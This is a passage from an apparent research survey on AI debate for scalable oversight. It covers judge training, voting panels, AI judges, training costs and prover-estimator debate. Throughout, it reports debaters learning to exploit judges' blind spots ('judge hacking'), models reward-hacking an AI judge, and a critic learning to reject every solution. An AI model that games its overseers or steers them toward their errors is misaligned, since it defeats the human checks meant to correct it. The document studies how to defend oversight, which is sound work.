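Bowkis and colleagues make the same point about AI research in general, arguing that optimisation concentrates mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* distinguishes the questions people are normally asked from those that reach the judge once the debaters have learned to play well. Judges might be wrong about only 2% of the questions people are normally asked, yet debaters could steer nearly every debate towards those questions.

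One response is to design the debate so that a few judge errors can't decide it. In the post's proposal, Alice argues that a statement is true, and her opponent Bob may overrule the judge's answers on a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions. Alice can then win only if her argument survives errors on any such fraction. This wouldn't help if $\varepsilon$ were a fraction of ordinary questions and the debaters had steered the debate to the questions judges get wrong. The proposal also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

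When a dishonest debater finds a new trick, the honest debater has every reason to expose it. Training should therefore teach judges to understand the objection and change their minds, since they don't need to recognise the trick by themselves. In many practice debates, the first speech should be convincing and the reply should show what is wrong with it. In others, the reply should be the misleading speech, so that judges don't just learn to trust the last speaker.

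This skill may hold up better than a memorised list of tricks, but this would need testing. A tester could train new debaters against judges who have taken the course, then measure the judges' accuracy again. If it drops back to its level before the course, the judges had only learned the old debaters' habits. Adding new tricks to the course would help for a while, but somebody has to discover each one first, and a trick that fools every judge is harder to discover because the judges don't disagree.

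### An experiment that combines training and expertise

None of the main experiments with human judges randomly assigned which judges were trained. Michael and colleagues, Khan and colleagues and the COVID-19 researchers all used selected or practised judges, so their results can't show how much training improves judging. An experiment that randomly assigned training and also compared experts with lay judges would help a developer decide which kind of judge to pay for.

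The experiment needs four groups: lay judges and experts in the field, each with and without training. Researchers can't assign expertise at random, but they can randomly choose which lay judges and which experts get the training. The untrained groups should spend the same amount of time on the same practice debates, without lessons, scores or feedback. Otherwise the trained groups might do better only because they had more practice. All four groups should then judge the same new debates, so that no group gets an easier set.

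By the usual standards, detecting an increase in accuracy from 70% to 75% takes this many independent verdicts in each of the two groups being compared:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[0.70\times0.30+0.75\times0.25\bigr]}{(0.75-0.70)^2}\approx1{,}250.$$

The total depends on what the researchers want to know. The table assumes that all four groups have accuracies of about 70% to 75%.

| Effect to detect | Verdicts in each of the four groups | Total |
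|---|---|---|
| Training adds 5 points on average, with lay judges and experts taken together | 625 | 2,500 |
| Training adds 5 points for lay judges, and the same for experts, tested separately | 1,250 | 5,000 |
| Training adds 5 points more for lay judges than for experts, or the reverse | 2,500 | 10,000 |

Verdicts from one judge aren't independent, because some people are better judges than others. If judges' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and each judge gives 20 verdicts, the required sample grows by about 24%. The second version of the experiment then needs 78 judges per group, or 312 in all. At the rates for lay judges and for Mercor's experts, their pay would total about $135,000, more than half of it for the five hours of training or practice. The debates and answer checking would cost extra.

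Finding enough questions may be harder than funding the experiment. If five judges from each group read every debate, the experiment needs about 310 questions whose answers are known for certain but that experts often get wrong. The effect of training may also vary between debates, which would make the estimate less precise.

#### Measuring more than average accuracy

Research on AI assistance shows that an unchanged average can hide a harmful change. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had 416 people evaluate 3,957 items, such as possible deception by an AI or a plan that might be unsafe. The majority answer of three people was right 62.5% of the time without AI assistance, and 61.7% or 64.5% of the time with it, depending on the method.

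However, on items the AI answered wrongly when working alone, people's accuracy fell from about 36% to about 21% with either method. On items it answered correctly, their accuracy rose by 7 to 12 percentage points. The assisted people made more of the AI's mistakes, although Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't prove that the assistance caused this.

A course could have a similar effect if the more fluent side happened to be right in most of the practice debates. Judges would learn to trust fluency, and their average score might rise while they got worse at catching fluent liars. Researchers should report accuracy separately for the debates that most untrained judges get wrong. They should also test the judges again after three months, in a subject the course didn't cover, and with debaters trained on the verdicts of people who had taken the course.

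If trained lay judges are as accurate as untrained experts in those later tests, a developer would save about $12 per short debate by using the lay judges, and would recover the cost of the course after seven verdicts. If training helps only the experts, it would cost about $400 per person at $86 an hour, which a developer could still justify for people who will judge hundreds of debates.

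## How to combine several judges, human or AI

Even trained judges get some debates wrong. A developer can have several people judge the same debate separately and accept the majority's choice, so one person's mistake is outvoted if most of the others judge correctly. AI models can also replace some or all of the people at a much lower cost.

### What a majority vote adds

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the effect of voting in 1785. Suppose an odd number of judges $n$ each have the same probability $p$ of being right, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right with probability

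$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

If three judges are each right 70% of the time and make their errors independently, all three are right in 34.3% of debates and exactly two are right in another 44.1%. The majority is therefore right in 78.4%.

| Accuracy of each judge | Majority of 3 | Majority of 7 | Majority of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 43% | 39% | 38% |
| 60% | 65% | 71% | 73% |
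| 70% | 78% | 87% | 90% |
| 84% | 93% | 98% | 99% |

*Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (2022) points out that larger panels give worse verdicts if each judge is even slightly less accurate than chance. This can happen in debates, since Carro and colleagues' judges with the wrong general belief were right only 44% of the time. A tester should therefore measure individual judges' accuracy before paying for a panel.

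A majority vote of nine lay judges who are each right 70% of the time matches one expert who is right 90% of the time. But at the rates given earlier, the nine cost about $30 per short debate, compared with about $16 for an expert paid $86 an hour. A developer can save money by asking the lay judges one at a time and stopping as soon as five agree. This gives the same result as asking all nine, but takes an average of 6.9 verdicts, which cost about $23. Large lay panels therefore make sense mainly where experts are unavailable, very expensive or not much more accurate.

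### Why shared errors remove the gain

Judges who vote in secret can still make correlated errors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, votes are correlated whenever several voters share an influence, such as evidence or a way of thinking. All the judges on a panel read the same debate, so if the honest debater leaves out the decisive argument, none of them sees it.

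Suppose judges are right 90% of the time in two thirds of debates, but only 30% of the time in the rest, where the wrong side uses a trick that fools most judges. Each judge is right 70% of the time overall. A panel of three is right in 72% of debates, a panel of seven in 71% and a panel of nine in 70%, which is no better than a single judge. A very large panel would be right in only 67%, because it would get virtually every ordinary debate right and virtually every misleading one wrong.

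The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a condition under which larger panels don't do worse. Debates on which judges are right 30% of the time must be no more common than debates on which they are right 70% of the time, and likewise for 40% and 60%, and so on. The example above breaks this condition. Training debaters could easily break it too, because it rewards them for finding whatever misleads most judges.

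Shared errors can remove nearly all the benefit of voting. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had 16 small AI models mark answers to questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning. The best model was right 89.55% of the time. The researchers then formed every possible jury of three from the five best models, and majority voting added only 0.06 percentage points. If the models' errors had been independent, such juries would have been right about 96% of the time. The models were given the reference answers, which made the task much easier than judging a debate.

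A tester can measure the benefit of voting without assuming that the judges' errors are independent. If nine judges read every test debate, the tester can repeatedly draw three, five or seven of them at random and see how often the majority is right. Once larger panels are no more accurate, the money is better spent on more accurate or more varied judges.

### What voting added in debates about technology

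Carro and colleagues tested voting by combining verdicts that people had given separately. After their experiments, they sorted 216 judges into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. Most members had started with the right general belief about the technology in half the groups, and with the wrong one in the other half. The table compares these groups with the 92 people in the main debate experiment.

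| General belief of the judge, or of most of the group | Single judge, before → after | Majority of three, before → after | Vote weighted by confidence, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 61.7% → 70.2% | 66.7% → 83.3% | 72.2% → 86.1% |
| Wrong | 20.0% → 44.4% | 19.4% → 41.7% | 19.4% → 44.4% |
| All | 41.3% → 57.6% | 43.1% → 62.5% | 45.8% → 65.3% |

Accuracy rose by a statistically significant 19.4 points (p = 0.028) with both kinds of voting, but that figure compares votes before and after the debate, so most of the gain comes from the debate. Among the 216 people, 43 switched to the right answer and 15 switched away from it, a net gain of 13 points. Voting magnified this gain because it raises accuracy that is above 50% and lowers accuracy that is below it. If individual accuracy rises from 45% to 58%, the accuracy of a majority vote among three independent judges rises from 43%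 to 62%, a gain of 19 points instead of 13.

Final accuracy, a fairer comparison, was 4.9 points higher with majority voting than with single judges, and 7.7 points higher with weighted voting. Both voting methods used three times as many judges per debate, and neither difference is statistically significant with so few groups. The result also depends on which single judges are used for comparison. The people who later took part in group discussions were right 63.0% of the time on their own, slightly more often than the groups that voted.

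Across all the experiments, 324 people read a debate alone and then answered the question it was about. They were right 58.6% of the time. Condorcet's theorem predicts that a majority vote of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right 63% of the time, very close to the observed 62.5%. But with 72 groups, the true figure could easily be 11 points higher or lower. Carro and colleagues could get a steadier estimate from the same data by regrouping the judges many times.

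### Using the judges' confidence

In weighted voting, each judge's vote counts in proportion to their stated confidence, so one judge who is 90% confident outvotes two who are each 40% confident. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, weighted votes were right in 47 of the 72 groups and simple majorities in 45. A difference of two groups is only weak evidence that weighting helps.

If a tester has measured each judge's accuracy, Bayes' rule gives better weights. A vote from a judge who is right with probability $p$ multiplies the odds on that answer by

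$$\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

An expert who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds that their chosen answer is correct by 9, and a lay judge who is right 60% of the time multiplies them by 1.5. Five lay judges who agree multiply the odds by $1.5^5=7.6$, so the expert outvotes five of them but not six. This assumes that the judges' errors are independent and that their accuracies were measured on enough test debates. UK AISI lists as open questions both giving less weight to a judge's less confident verdicts and giving less weight to poorly calibrated judges.

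Multiplying odds also gives a lot of power to any judge who states an extreme probability. If ten judges each give an answer a 70% chance and one gives it 0.01%, that judge outweighs the other ten. *RoPoLL*, a 2026 paper on juries of AI models, proves that one corrupted judge can bias an ordinary average of scores without limit, and proposes a more robust average that tolerates errors from up to half the jury. Probabilities can't go beyond 0 and 1, so averaging them is less vulnerable than multiplying odds, but taking the median, which is 70% in the example above, is safer still.

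#### Keeping only the confident verdicts

Another use of confidence is to throw out doubtful verdicts. Carro and colleagues' judges were right 61.3% of the time overall. When they reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100, they were right 74.0% of the time. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75.0% and left 27.6% of the verdicts. With only about 60 verdicts left, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 84%. The verdicts below 85 were right about 56% of the time.

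Judges in Khan et al. did much better with a similar filter, but the most confident judges in Liu et al. were right less than half the time. A developer should therefore test the filter on each kind of question before relying on it.

The developer also has to decide what to do with debates left without a verdict. It could give each one to new judges until one of them is confident. If confidence varied only between people, this would take about 3.6 judges per debate, slightly more than a panel of three. But if some debates leave nearly everyone unsure, the first confident judge may just be overconfident. A limit of four or five judges, after which the debate gets no verdict, would reduce this risk.

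### Does it help if judges discuss the debate?

So far, discussion doesn't seem to make human judges more accurate. Carro and colleagues had 127 people read a debate, give a verdict and then join a text chat. In each chat, two to four judges and a neutral coordinator talked for 3 to 10 minutes, and the judges didn't have to agree. Accuracy went from 63.0% before the chat to 62.2% after it, because six people switched to the right answer and seven switched away from it. Average confidence rose from 66 to 71. A small benefit is still possible, but a gain of much more than five percentage points of accuracy is unlikely.

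Earlier research gave some reason to expect better results from discussion. Carro and colleagues and UK AISI both cite a 2018 experiment by Joaquín Navajas and colleagues in which brief discussions in small groups improved collective accuracy. But those groups were estimating quantities, so one person's high guess could offset another's low one, whereas judges choosing between two answers can't settle on one in between. Judges who have all read the same transcript may also have little to tell each other. Discussion might help more if one of them knew the field.

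If judges do talk to each other, the developer should collect their verdicts and confidence beforehand and count those. After the discussion, their errors are no longer independent, and their extra confidence doesn't reflect extra accuracy.

### The case for a diverse jury

According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* that diverse juries might make it harder for dishonest debaters to win through judges' errors. When three judges each fall for a different trick, each trick wins only one vote, but if they all fall for the same one, the jury is no better than a single judge.

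Suppose we pick judges at random from a large pool. A trick that fools 40% of the pool wins 40% of debates with a single judge, but only 29% with a jury of seven that decides by majority vote. A trick that fools 60% of the pool wins 60% of debates with a single judge and 71% with the jury. Juries therefore reduce the reward for tricks that fool a minority of the pool and increase it for tricks that fool a majority. Recruiting more varied judges helps if some tricks that would have fooled a majority then fool only a minority.

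One way to combine judges is to choose panels with a mix of prior beliefs. On Carro and colleagues' figures, random panels of three would be right about 79% of the time if 80% of the pool held the right general belief, but only about 46% of the time if 20% did. Single judges would be right 65% and 50% of the time, so voting makes the mix of beliefs matter more. If half the panels were chosen to have a majority with the right belief and half a majority with the wrong one, accuracy would be about 62.5% in both cases. That is much less accurate than random panels when most people are right, but it protects the developer when most people are wrong, and the developer usually doesn't know which is true.

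Voudouris, Witte and Akata leave four design questions open: how to handle judges' confidence, which kinds of diversity matter, whether judges should deliberate, and whether people and AI models should serve together. Carro and colleagues offer early evidence on all four, but their debaters argued for assigned answers and never adapted to the jury. Voudouris, Witte and Akata consider it crucial that a jury judges accurately even on the worst claims a debater could steer it toward, which average accuracy doesn't measure. To test this, a researcher would have to train debaters on a diverse jury's verdicts and see whether the debaters find tricks that fool most of its members.

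### Can AI judges make up for the shortage of people?

AI judges could read every debate in a training run, which people can't. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, AI judges given human-like profiles of demographic details and beliefs about COVID-19 were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for AI judges without profiles.

Carro and colleagues got mixed results. The table shows six of their AI judges without any assigned beliefs.

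| AI judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's rise and Gemma's fall were statistically significant. The first five models scored far above the human judges' 57.6% both before they read anything and at the end. The questions were about published facts, and the models had probably learned many of the answers in training, so their final scores are weak evidence of how well they judge debates.

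#### Why the two studies differ

Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold either the right or the wrong general belief, so that some judges would start out wrong. Before the debate, the models' specific answers matched the assigned belief 87% of the time, so their average accuracy had to start near 50%. Debate rarely led the judges with the wrong belief to the right answer. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved most among the larger models, but only from 3.5% to 20.2%, a smaller gain than people with the wrong belief made.

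Carro and colleagues suggest that the profiles in the COVID-19 study may have suppressed less of the models' knowledge. Their own instructions may also have been confusing, because they told the models to answer from the assigned point of view but to revise it if the debate gave them strong reasons. A model that kept a false belief may just have been following the first part of the instructions.

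Stored knowledge doesn't easily explain why human-like profiles added 8.7 points in the COVID-19 study, since judges without profiles presumably knew the same facts. Developers shouldn't count on profiles to improve AI judges until other researchers repeat that result.

When judges can't know the answer in advance, the older evidence favours people over AI. Khan and colleagues hid the story from their judges, and people were more accurate in every format. Their models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones might well do better. Their method is still a good way to test AI judges. A tester can use hidden texts, or facts newer than the model's training data, and count how many of the AI judge's initial mistakes the debate corrects.

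### Panels of AI judges

Because AI verdicts are cheap, a developer may want to use many copies of the same model as judges. Carro and colleagues tried panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, two assigned one belief and the third assigned the opposite. Majority voting was right 53.8% of the time and weighted voting 55.3%, and the debate did not significantly improve accuracy with either method. When the copies discussed the question, final accuracy was 50.0%, and when they had to agree on an answer, it was 44.0%. Panels of seven did no better than panels of three.

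The copies tended to conform to the majority. During discussion, judges in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%. Judges in the minority also gave up right answers somewhat more often than wrong ones, but this difference may be due to chance. In panels where most judges held the right belief, requiring agreement lowered accuracy from 92.6% to 81.9%. Conformity to the majority can't explain this drop, so some of those panels must have sided with the lone dissenter or failed to agree.

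In panels of seven judges, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% when the panel mixed different models, while accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1% when all seven were copies of one model. The judges in the mixed panels also had different demographic profiles, so the improvement could come from the profiles, the models or both. Laddha and colleagues, however, found that discussion lowered accuracy in every setup they tried, including one with several kinds of model. Voting would take less computation than discussion, but Carro and colleagues didn't test it in mixed panels.

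### Putting people and AI models on the same jury

Carro and colleagues also had 105 people discuss a debate with two AI models after reading it. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%. Nine people switched to the right answer and six switched away from it, so the gain could easily be chance. The researchers had told the models to argue for opposite answers, so the people in effect read a second short debate, and the experiment doesn't show what happens when AI judges give their own opinions. Carro and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Abels and Lenaerts in which mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than groups of either alone.

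A jury of two AI models and one person needs less human time than it seems to. The person's vote matters only when the models disagree, so the developer can skip it the rest of the time without changing a single verdict. Suppose each model is right 80% of the time, the person is right 70% of the time, and all their errors are independent. The models disagree in 32% of debates, and the jury is right in

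$$0.64+0.32\times0.7=86.4\%$$

of them. The person judges only about a third of the debates, and both models are wrong in only 4%.

If the models share errors, they will more often both be wrong about the same debate, so people should also judge a random sample of the debates on which the models agree. That sample matters most during training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that models trained directly on an AI judge's rewards learn to exploit the judge, and that debate reduces this exploitation.

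## How to decide whether verdicts are good enough to train on

A judge can do well on a test and still give verdicts that make a model worse when it is trained on them. The result also depends on which verdicts are wrong and whether the judge stays accurate as the debaters learn from its verdicts.

### From a verdict to a changed model

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by a Google DeepMind team, shows how training on verdicts works. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model does the judging.) One model plays both debaters, solving a maths problem as Alice and criticising the solution as Bob. The researchers run an AI judge eight times on each debate to decide whether Alice's answer is right, then average the verdicts. If six of the eight favour Alice, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25.

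A reward usually counts as high if it is higher than the rewards for other attempts at the same question. In *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, Wells and colleagues (2026) ran eight debates on each question and subtracted each role's average reward from its reward in each debate. If Alice's eight answers average 0.5, training makes an answer that scored 0.75 more likely and one that scored 0.25 less likely. The updated model then takes part in the next batch of debates, usually in front of the same judge.

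A judge who is equally strict with every answer does little harm, because the strictness lowers all eight rewards by the same amount and this subtraction cancels it out. A preference for long answers does more harm, because the model can learn to write longer ones.

People are too slow to supply all these rewards. Wells and colleagues used 512 debates per training step and estimated that 100 steps cost about $250 in computing. For the same run, lay judges taking 11 minutes per debate at $18 an hour would need about 9,400 hours and cost $169,000. Human verdicts are therefore usually used indirectly, for example to train the model that judges the debates. The DeepMind team expects people to write the rules of the debate and audit the results instead of judging each answer.

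### How much random errors cost

Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability $q$, and the judge is right with probability $p$ whichever answer the model gives. The judge then accepts the model's answer with probability

$$qp+(1-q)(1-p)=(1-p)+(2p-1)q.$$

The $1-p$ term is the same whatever the model does, so it disappears when the algorithm subtracts the average, and only $(2p-1)q$ affects what the model learns. If checking its working makes the model right 10 percentage points more often, its reward rises by 10 points with a perfect judge, by only 4 with a judge who is right 70% of the time, and not at all with a judge who is right half the time.

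The verdicts stay about as noisy while the signal shrinks. When a judge accepts roughly half of all answers, the variance of a single verdict is close to 1/4 however good the judge is. The number of verdicts needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of that difference, so the number needed in training grows roughly as

$$\frac{1}{(2p-1)^2}.$$

The table applies this to three accuracies from earlier experiments. The fourth column shows how many verdicts you need for each way of working, with and without checking, to detect by the usual standards that checking makes the model right 60% of the time instead of 50%.

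| Judge accuracy | Signal, $2p-1$ | Verdicts that equal one perfect verdict | Verdicts to notice that checking helps | Cost of the signal in one perfect verdict, at $3.30 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1 | 380 | $3.30 |
| 84% (debates about hidden stories) | 0.68 | 2.2 | 840 | $7 |
| 70% (COVID-19 claims) | 0.40 | 6.3 | 2,400 | $21 |
| 57.6% (Carro and colleagues' technology questions) | 0.15 | 43 | 17,000 | $143 |

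For about $25, an expert who charges $86 an hour and is right 90% of the time provides as much training signal as one perfect verdict. The same signal costs far more from a lay judge who is right 57.6% of the time, but slightly less from one who is right 70% of the time. If errors are random and new debates are cheap, single verdicts on many debates provide more signal than panel votes on fewer debates. Nine lay judges who are each right 70% of the time provide more than twice as much signal by judging nine debates separately as by voting on one.

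In this calculation, raising accuracy from 70% to 75% helps as much as collecting 56% more verdicts. When several judges vote on the same debate, it helps as much as collecting 75% more verdicts, because better judges also disagree with each other less.

Using a judge's stated probabilities can reduce the number of verdicts needed for training. Suppose a judge is right 95% of the time in half the debates and 60% of the time in the other half, and states those probabilities. If the debaters' rewards depend only on who wins, it takes 3.3 of this judge's verdicts to equal one from a perfect judge. If the rewards depend on the stated probabilities, it takes 2.4. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, debaters trained on the logarithm of the judge's confidence, or a similar measure, won about 70% of their debates against debaters trained only on which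 speech the judge preferred. The researchers had first trained that judge to give well-calibrated probabilities. With an overconfident judge, large mistakes would have more effect on the rewards.

So random errors make training more expensive, but they don't bias it. A developer with enough money could even use judges who are right 57.6% of the time, as long as their errors really were random.

### What systematic errors do

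Suppose judges are right on 84% of the verdicts they give for nine tenths of the questions, but on only 30% for the other tenth, where most judges share a misconception. Their overall accuracy is 78.6%, which looks respectable.

On that tenth of the questions, the wrong answer wins 70% of its debates, so training makes the model more likely to give that answer. With more verdicts, the model learns this error more reliably.

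The share of debates that depend on the misconception can also grow. A debater with the wrong answer wins 70% of these debates but only 16% of ordinary ones, so it has a strong incentive to steer ordinary debates toward the misconception. The honest debater will try to steer them back, and the rules of the debate partly determine who succeeds.

| Debates that turn on the misconception | Judge accuracy | Signal | Verdicts that equal one perfect verdict |
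|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78.6% | 0.57 | 3.1 |
| 25% | 70.5% | 0.41 | 5.9 |
| 50% | 57.0% | 0.14 | 51 |
| 75% | 43.5% | −0.13 | No number is enough |

Once the share passes 63%, the judges are wrong more often than right and training rewards wrong answers overall, even though the judges themselves haven't changed. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris warns of the same kind of steering toward a judge's blind spots.

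Training hard against any fixed judge tends to produce judge hacking. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) found that small models trained without debate became more convincing but not detectably more accurate, though more capable judges were generally fooled less.

### Debates that could tolerate some mistakes

The proposal to let Bob overrule the judge on a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions is based on Geoffrey Irving's model of human error, published by UK AISI in 2025. The model assumes that judges are wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions drawn from some distribution $\mu$, but that nobody knows which ones.

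Suppose Alice argues that a bridge design is safe, her argument leads to 100 small questions for the judge, and Bob can overrule five of the judge's answers. If the argument needs all 100 answers to favour her, she loses. If it needs only 90, she wins as long as at least 95 favour her before Bob intervenes.

#### Which questions count?

The result depends on what the 5% is a share of. If it is a share of all the questions people normally face, the 100 questions about this bridge are a tiny part of the total, so Bob could overrule all of them and Alice could never win. A reader made a similar objection in the comments on the post, using the example of whether a computer program ever stops running.

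If the 5% is a share of the questions that trained debaters bring to the judge, Bob can overrule only five. The assumption is then harder to satisfy, because the debaters have learned to look for questions that judges get wrong, but a developer can read those questions in the transcripts and test judges on them.

Replies under the post suggest two ways to set $\varepsilon$. On questions that a larger team of experts with more time can answer more accurately, the developer can compare the judges' answers with the team's. If the team finds that judges were wrong on 15 of 300 such questions, the error rate is probably between 3% and 8%, so $\varepsilon$ should be at least 8%. If the team would be no more accurate than the judges, the developer can raise $\varepsilon$ until the system stops making progress on its task and then lower it a little. This second method finds roughly the largest $\varepsilon$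 that still allows progress, but doesn't show whether that value is large enough.

#### Putting the rule into practice

Bob can't list in advance every question he would overrule, so UK AISI proposes saving a copy of him before the debate and asking the copy about each question, resetting it every time. The developer can then give the copy a random sample of questions to check that it doesn't overrule too many. But the copy hasn't seen the debate, so it has to anticipate a great deal, and the post doesn't solve this problem.

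Irving's model is useful even to developers who never build this debate. It implies that an argument resting on one delicate judgment is risky to train on, even if the judge usually gets such judgments right. An argument with several independent supports is safer, as long as the same misconception doesn't affect them all.

### What happened when researchers trained debaters

The training experiments show what can happen when debaters learn from an imperfect judge, but they used models as judges, so they don't directly measure human judges.

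#### An early success with hidden stories

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* used copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to debate questions about stories that the judge couldn't see. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which the researchers had trained on the human verdicts from experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues. Before that training, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although they were right only half the time.

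The debaters were trained against themselves. At each turn, the model wrote two speeches for the same side, and the training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in that side. On 433 test questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the debaters before this training (p < 0.000001). Consultants trained in the same way also became more convincing, but they did not make the judge more accurate.

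The debaters also learned the helpful habit of quoting more of the story, almost twice as many words by the end, while consultants quoted less than before. The judge was right in 77% of debates and in 75% of cases where it read two consultants who had never seen each other's speeches, so replies to the opponent seem to have mattered little. Most of the benefit seems to have come from seeing the case for both answers.

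#### Better rewards without training

Elasky and colleagues measured how accurate the rewards would be, but didn't train a model on them. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. In each pair, the stronger model debated and the weaker one judged. The study scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. Adding a critic improved the score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no significant difference in the other two.

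In the two pairs where debate failed, the judges checked less for themselves when they had a critique to read. Among the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, one of these judges had worked through the problem in 67% to 82% without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Further rounds of rebuttal made no difference in any pair, so a single critique provided almost all the benefit. This suggests that human judges could also save time by reading only one critique, but they too may stop checking for themselves.

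The update *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate helps when the judge is above a capability threshold, much as Irving and Askell conjectured. With only a handful of judge-critic pairs, it's hard to separate the effect of the judge's ability from that of the critic's.

#### Better answers from worse verdicts

Wells and colleagues trained their debaters on competition maths problems. A 30-billion-parameter model proposed and criticised solutions, and a weaker model judged them. The proposed solutions became more accurate during training. Their final accuracy was higher than with a consultant but lower than when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

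Meanwhile, in the longer version of the debate, the judge's accuracy fell sharply after about 50 steps, mainly because the critic learned to call every solution wrong and the judge started rejecting correct ones. The same thing happened more slowly with a stronger judge.

The answers may have kept improving anyway because the training compares each answer with other attempts at the same question. If the critic lowers the reward for every attempt, a correct one can still do slightly better than the rest. Wells and colleagues warn against reading too much into the result, because it comes from a single random seed and they had worked harder on the instructions for debate than on those for consultancy. They suggest penalising critics for baseless objections, or having both sides give their final statements at the same time so that the critic doesn't get the last word.

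#### Debate against a judge alone

The DeepMind experiment is the strongest evidence that debate can make training safer. The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems by itself. The model being trained started slightly below that but soon overtook the judge. Except in one comparison run, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

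| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while rewards kept rising |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| Known answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers. The gain is only 2 percentage points, but the last column matters more. Without known answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that stays near its peak is much safer than one the developer has to stop at the right moment.

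The researchers also told the model to give wrong answers. Accuracy started much lower, but training raised it to a similar peak. This is a mild test, since an instruction is probably easier to overcome than a tendency the model has learned.

Debate worked only with restrictions on the critic. In early trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate, and accuracy fell sharply. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they can also stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Two simpler changes without a critic, showing the judge pairs of solutions and asking for numbered steps, did worse than the judge alone. Using a critic that didn't learn along with the model was no better than using none.

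Debate also needed more training steps to reach its peak, partly because only about half of each batch taught the model to solve problems. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, so a model could earn a full reward for a correct answer with faulty reasoning.

#### What this leaves unknown about people

Each AI judge stayed the same throughout training. Human judges tire, but they also learn, and may become suspicious of a trick after seeing it several times. Nobody knows whether tiring or learning would have the stronger effect over months of judging. A judge model trained on earlier human verdicts would do neither, so it would keep making the same mistakes until somebody updated it.

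The DeepMind judge and debaters were also closely related models, so they may have shared blind spots that people don't have. People have other blind spots, such as those caused by political loyalties, that a maths experiment wouldn't reveal.

Carro and colleagues' human and AI judges responded differently to debate, so generalising from one to the other is risky. The human judges' 57.6% accuracy also comes from debates between models that had never been trained on human verdicts. Accuracy could fall once debaters learn what persuades people, or rise if honest debaters learn to explain themselves better.

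### Arguments too large for anyone to check

Even a perfect judge can give the wrong verdict if nobody can find the mistake. A debate normally narrows a large question to a small one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a long piece of code. The critic says that one function returns the wrong value, the dispute narrows to a library the function uses, and the judge only has to check which version of the library is installed.

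Suppose Alice gives an argument with 100 steps, all of which have to be true. One is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob can only pick a step at random, and 99 times out of 100 he picks a true one. The judge correctly says the step is true, and Alice wins with a false conclusion. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. The debate about water squirting from two pipes is a real example.

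In prover-estimator debate, Bob no longer has to find the false step. He gives a probability for each step, and Alice has to say which of his probabilities is wrong and whether it is too high or too low. In a simplified version of the example, Bob gives every step 99%. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 100 are true is

$$0.99^{100}\approx 37\%,$$

so Alice's conclusion is more likely false than true. To rescue it, she has to show that some estimate is too low. But any step she picks is true 99% of the time, just as Bob said, so she gains nothing on average.

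This protection can also make a correct argument of this kind lose. If all 100 steps were true, each of Bob's estimates would be only one point too low, so Alice would gain very little by challenging one. She needs what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a stable argument, whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. For instance, she might run 100 tests on her code, any 60 of which would be enough to show that it works. Bob could then reject her conclusion only by making large errors, and she could point to one of them.

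Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can win if her argument is stable, and that an honest Bob can win on average against a false argument, stable or not, without much more computing power than Alice. Three of the co-authors found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem. The proof still assumes that the human judges the small question at the end correctly. Buhl and colleagues list good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as two separate requirements for debate to work.

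### Checks before and during training

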